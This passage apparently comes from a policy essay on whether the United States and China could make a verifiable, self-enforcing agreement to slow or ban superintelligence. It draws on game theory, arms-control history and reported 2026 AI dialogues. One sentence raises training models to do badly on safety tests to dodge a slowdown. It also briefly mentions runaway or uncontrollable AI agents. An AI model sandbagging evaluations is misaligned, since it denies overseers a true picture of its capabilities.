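Katzke and Futerman think a secret superintelligence project would be hard to hide. They cite Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control works best when a technology's military uses are easy to tell from its civilian ones and when it is not part of everyday economic and military life. AI in general meets neither condition. But Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and that nobody would depend on a system that did not yet exist.

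They also argue that verification doesn't have to be close to perfect, because they see the race as a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do so. Monitoring would not have to be very good to provide that much confidence, but the 11% figure depends on how bad they assume racing to be. In the forum essay's model, a state that saw a 12% chance of losing control needed to be 81% confident that its rival would hold back.

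The first argument is weaker. Frontier developers already run enormous data centres for ordinary customers, and can move chips from serving them to research. Satellite images of a data centre do not show which purpose its chips are serving. A superintelligence project might also grow out of normal product development, without a separate site or a clear starting date. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that detection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less compute.

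Harack and colleagues assume that both will happen, and still expect states to be able to verify compliance with rules for data centres after several years of work. Their approach would let rivals check the work done inside ordinary commercial data centres, so it does not rely on a dangerous project looking different from the outside. Such checks would require far more cooperation than watching construction sites from space.

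## Could an agreement between states hold?

Inspectors can report that a state has broken an agreement, but no court or police force can make it stop. The other parties have to respond themselves by resuming their own work, cutting off trade or, in an extreme case, using force. An agreement therefore lasts only as long as each state would rather keep it than leave or cheat.

### What keeps a state in an agreement

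The economist Scott Barrett explained in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and later books that an environmental treaty holds only if joining it and complying with it are each in a state's own interest. The other members must also be willing to carry out the penalty for leaving, because a threat that would mainly hurt those who made it is not credible.

A simplified version of his argument, with invented numbers, has ten identical countries. Each country that holds back gives up 5 units of benefit and provides 2 units to every country, including itself.

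| Countries holding back | Each of them gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 15 | – |

Two countries would lose by holding back on their own, so the smallest worthwhile agreement has three members. It is stable because if one leaves, the other two stop holding back as well, and the one that left gets 0 instead of 1. A country that leaves a four-member agreement gets 6 instead of 3, because the other three keep holding back. The agreement therefore shrinks back to three, although each country would get 15 if all ten took part. Barrett concluded that when countries have the most to gain from cooperating, a treaty that enforces itself may attract only a few of them.

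AI is an easier case in one way, because only the United States and China are near the frontier. Like each of the three members in the example, each state knows that the agreement would end if it left. But the threat to resume racing also has to be believable. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the best reply to a rival that races, so a state that cheats should expect the other to race too. In chicken, a state that fears a shared disaster does better to keep holding back, and a rival that knows this can cheat without fear that the state will resume racing. The state would then need another way to punish cheating, such as a trade ban.

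Barrett thought getting states to take part was harder than making them comply. Most treaties let members withdraw, so a penalty large enough to stop a state from leaving will also stop it from openly breaking the rules. But a state that cheats in secret avoids the penalty and keeps the benefits of membership.

### The people behind the negotiators

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which each leader negotiates with foreign governments and also with legislators, companies and voters at home. Putnam called the set of all agreements that the domestic side would accept the leader's "win-set". Two leaders can make a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

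Suppose the American and Chinese presidents are negotiating how long a joint pause should last. China's leadership thinks a pause of less than six months is not worth the trouble of admitting inspectors. The American president would accept a year, but Congress will accept at most four months. The talks fail, even though both presidents wanted a pause. If voters persuade Congress to accept eight months, the two countries could agree on any length from six to eight months.

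The United States can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the Senate votes for it, so opponents need to win over only 34 of the 100 senators. Companies that say they cannot slow down without an international agreement can help to prevent one by lobbying those senators. A president can make an agreement without a Senate vote, but a successor can drop it, as Donald Trump did in 2018 with Barack Obama's nuclear deal with Iran. Foreign governments know this and may offer less in return.

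Congress may also limit what Trump can offer China, which would probably want access to better chips. Some of the Democrats who will soon control Congress want to pause advanced AI. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes an analyst who says the Democrats are signalling that they will push for stricter chip controls. Democrats could thus support a slowdown while making it harder for Trump to win China's agreement to one.

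Chatham House, a London think tank, doubts that China or the United States could currently accept an enforceable agreement. It argues that China cannot let outsiders see confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its companies internationally when it can regulate them at home. But the United States does have an incentive, because an agreement could restrain Chinese developers, whom American law cannot control. The objection about confidentiality is more serious, although the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose is meant to let states check a model without revealing it.

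Domestic groups can also make a deal easier. For example, the July statement by AI company employees made it a little safer for an American president to negotiate one.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed that it would hold a formal dialogue with the United States on governing AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Officials held the first session in September during trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

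Xi came to Washington later that month. According to a White House fact sheet on the visit, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced the same two points but called the technology AI, not "super intelligence", the term that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use.

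Xi Jinping said that China and the United States could compete but "may cooperate even more", and that people must keep AI under their control, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). After the visit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

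Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the incident channel before the summit, suggested an agenda for later talks. According to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), it could include protocols for dealing with uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. In a speech on 10 November, he said he also expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. But The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his warning that both should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

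Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced new chip restrictions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, and that the two sides would draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. The next day Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

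No written statement released after the talks mentions the military understanding, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide what counts as a major action and whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is really making the decision. President Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was narrower, but the White House put it in writing.

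None of these agreements limits how fast either country may develop AI, how much compute it may use or what it may build. The Korea Times understood the exchange due by November to be the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The incident channel could still be useful. Neither country gains if it mistakes a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, so both have a reason to use the channel even if they distrust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 for similar reasons. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. A government may also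 be reluctant to admit that it has lost control of a system, or refuse to talk. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

### Trade penalties and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to cut their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans. Members also had to stop trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

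Trade penalties can make the ten-country agreement hold. Suppose each member cuts off trade worth 0.5 to each outsider and loses nothing by doing so. Once seven countries are in, an outsider gets 10.5 by staying out and 11 by joining, so the rest join. With six or fewer members, the penalty is too small to make joining worthwhile. Countries therefore need a way to reach seven members together. The Montreal Protocol, for example, took effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the substances it controls, had ratified it.

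Barrett gives the trade penalties much of the credit, but their effect is hard to separate from that of other advantages. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. Acting alone would have brought about $1.4 trillion for the same cost. The American government therefore had a reason to act whatever other countries did. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

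For AI, the obvious penalty is to cut off the supply of chips. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits and deny advanced chips to countries that refuse to do the same. This would put real pressure on a country with no chip industry, but it would work less well against China, which has already lost access to the best American chips. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are still allowed to buy because China is trying to build its own, though he thinks it is many years behind.

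Scientists can also check compliance with the Montreal Protocol by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of a banned CFC were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. An agreement on AI could not be checked this way, because an illegal training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere.

### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

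The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist from the programme defected in 1989, and the Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

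The scientist defected about 14 years after the ban took effect. With the payoffs used earlier, a state would comply despite a detection delay that long only if it thought the contest had less than about a 5% chance of ending in any given year. Few people who expect superintelligence soon would put the chance that low.

The Soviet case also shows the risk of relying on insiders to expose a secret programme. The programme involved far more people than the 287 in the earlier leak calculation, but it stayed hidden for more than a decade because a police state can make people keep quiet.

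The convention had some value. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, partly because President Nixon's advisers saw little military use for them, and no state openly claims a right to them today. Countries can keep to an unverified ban on something they do not much want. The Shenzhen understanding may hold for the same reason if generals prefer to make the most important decisions themselves. But in VOA's report, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the Chinese military wants to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations if nobody sets clear limits.

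Countries later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets without catching cheats. AI companies could make a similar argument against inspections of their own work.

### Limits between nuclear rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union verified limits on their nuclear weapons even though each had thousands of missiles aimed at the other. The first agreements, in 1972, relied mainly on satellites, which could show how many missile silos and submarines each country had but not how many warheads each missile carried. The negotiators therefore limited launchers, and both countries responded by putting more warheads on each missile. An AI agreement that limited only large data centres could likewise lead developers to work more on improving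 their algorithms.

On-site inspections came later. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, and inspectors from each side lived outside a missile factory in the other country for 13 years. New START, signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Rivals can therefore accept intrusive checks, but moving from satellite monitoring to resident inspectors took 15 years and a change in Soviet leadership.

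Most of these limits have since lapsed. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In 2019 it left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia suspended New START in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Verification let the parties check each other's compliance, but it could not make them want the limits. Trump called in September for new arms control talks that would also include China.

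### Where AI is different

The governments that signed the nuclear treaties owned the weapons. With AI, a government would have to bind private companies before it could keep its promise to a rival. An international limit therefore needs the kind of national law that Congress has not passed. Chatham House notes that regulators generally lack the computing power and staff to evaluate frontier models independently. A government might therefore break an agreement without knowing it.

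AI is also worth far more to the companies that make it than CFCs were to their producers. CFCs brought in only around 2% of the revenue of DuPont, the largest producer, which could also sell the substitutes. Anthropic and OpenAI have no other business that could replace their models. Giving up anthrax bombs does not harm a country's hospitals or factories, but limiting AI could delay new medicines as well as new dangers.

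The technology also changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. The United States and Russia took about a year to negotiate New START, even with decades of earlier treaties to build on. At its recent pace, Anthropic would release seven rounds of new models in that time. The Montreal Protocol reduces this delay by letting its members speed up the phase-out of listed chemicals with a two-thirds vote, which binds everyone without another round of ratification. An AI treaty could similarly let members lower a compute limit as algorithms improve. But the United States and China would have to trust the body that changed the limit, and in an agreement between only two countries, each could veto any change.

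### From shared tests to a ban

Proposals for an agreement differ mainly in how much states would have to give up.

| Proposal | What states give up | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tests and incident reports | Some secrecy | Nobody has to slow down |
| Conditional slowdown | Speed, once a danger sign appears | Agreeing that the sign has appeared |
| Single joint project | Separate national projects | Concentrated power |
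| Ban on superintelligence | Development beyond a fixed limit | Enforcement, and benefits lost or delayed |

Shared tests come closest to what Bessent described. If American and Chinese scientists ran the same tests and got the same alarming results, their governments would be more likely to agree about the danger. That matters because a mistaken belief about the other side's estimate of the danger can be enough to start a race. But test methods can be sensitive. A rival who sees a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon might learn what to ask the model.

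Under a conditional slowdown, neither country would have to act until models passed an agreed threshold, such as doing most AI research without human help. This appeals to governments that think the danger is far off, since they would give up nothing if they were right. However, a state that wanted to keep racing could dispute the test results or train its models to do badly on the tests. Amodei's call for worldwide coordination is a proposal of this kind, although he combines it with chip controls that Beijing regards as containment.

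A broader campaign wants states to stop before they reach superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In November 2026 the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on superintelligence and an urgent pause in advanced AI development, according to VOA.

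MIRI's 2025 draft agreement, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, is one of the most detailed plans for such a ban. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and restricted research that could lead to superintelligence. Owners would have to register and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, a training run at the limit would cost about $1.4 million, and an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to complete it.

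Scher and colleagues believe the plan could prevent superintelligence if states adopted it now, but they acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that better training methods could undermine the plan. Its limit is also well below the scale of today's leading models. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train successors the way they do now.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, dismissed the *Statement on Superintelligence* as too vague to turn into policy. MIRI's draft answers that objection, but not Amodei's view that a pause is undesirable as well as infeasible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, has since emphasised the harm of delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that people alive today will die of ageing and disease without a medical revolution,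 so they might rationally accept a considerable risk to get superintelligence sooner. His calculation deliberately leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if the risk ended in disaster.

### Countries that stay out

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States and China had about 90% of the computing power in the large AI systems it tracked. An agreement between them would therefore cover most of the relevant computing power at first. But companies could move their work to countries that had not signed, and those countries would have good reason to welcome them. Barrett described a similar problem in environmental treaties, which he called leakage, where a factory that closes in one country may reopen in another.

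The countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, would therefore have to take part. If they sold only to members, an outsider would have only the chips it already had. The penalty would grow as those chips wore out. It would not stop a country that already had enough chips, and a long pause might give outsiders time to build their own chip factories.

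Some people would go further than trade penalties. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to giving one state control over the others. Such threats need no higher authority to enforce them and work against countries that have signed no agreement. They also risk war, particularly if the target has nuclear weapons or the attacker misreads what a data centre is doing.

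Open-weight models make it easier for outsiders to keep up, because anyone with enough chips can go on improving them. If members kept publishing models up to the permitted limit, outsiders could start from there without paying for the earlier work. Members would probably have to restrict publication too. Many open-weight models come from China, so it would give up more than the United States and could reasonably ask for something in return.

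### Who would control the controllers?

An organisation that decided who could use the world's most powerful chips would have enormous power. Its leaders might protect their own governments' companies or use safety as an excuse to suppress a rival. That risk gives people who already distrust international institutions another reason to object. VOA quotes Trump complaining at Shenzhen about "globalist regulation".

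How dangerous an international AI organisation would be depends on its powers. A joint project could build a superintelligence, whereas inspectors who can only order chips to be switched off could not use them to do so. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a single international institution that alone could develop the most advanced AI, while everyone else observed a moratorium. This would end the race because only one project would remain, but the members would have to make sure that no person or country took it over.

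An agreement could also freeze the present ranking of states. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled atomic energy. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections and stop its own programme first. The Soviet government refused and tested a bomb three years later. The Chinese government may see a pause in AI development as a similar bargain if American export controls on chips stay in place.

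Smaller countries could object that an agreement between the United States and China divides control of AI between the two. China's foreign ministry says it wants the UN to play a central role in governing AI, according to The Express Tribune. A UN body would be more representative, but Chatham House warns that the UN's consensus process could reduce an agreement to the least that everyone will accept. As a compromise, the United States and China could agree on limits first and let other countries join later. The agreement could have a fixed expiry date, so that the two founders would have to justify renewing it.

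Katzke and Futerman warn that power could also become concentrated without an agreement, if the winner of a race gained a decisive advantage. For anyone who expects that outcome, the alternative to a powerful inspectorate is a single victorious government. If no country is likely to gain such an advantage, competition would keep power more widely spread than a strict ban would, and the case against a global authority is stronger.
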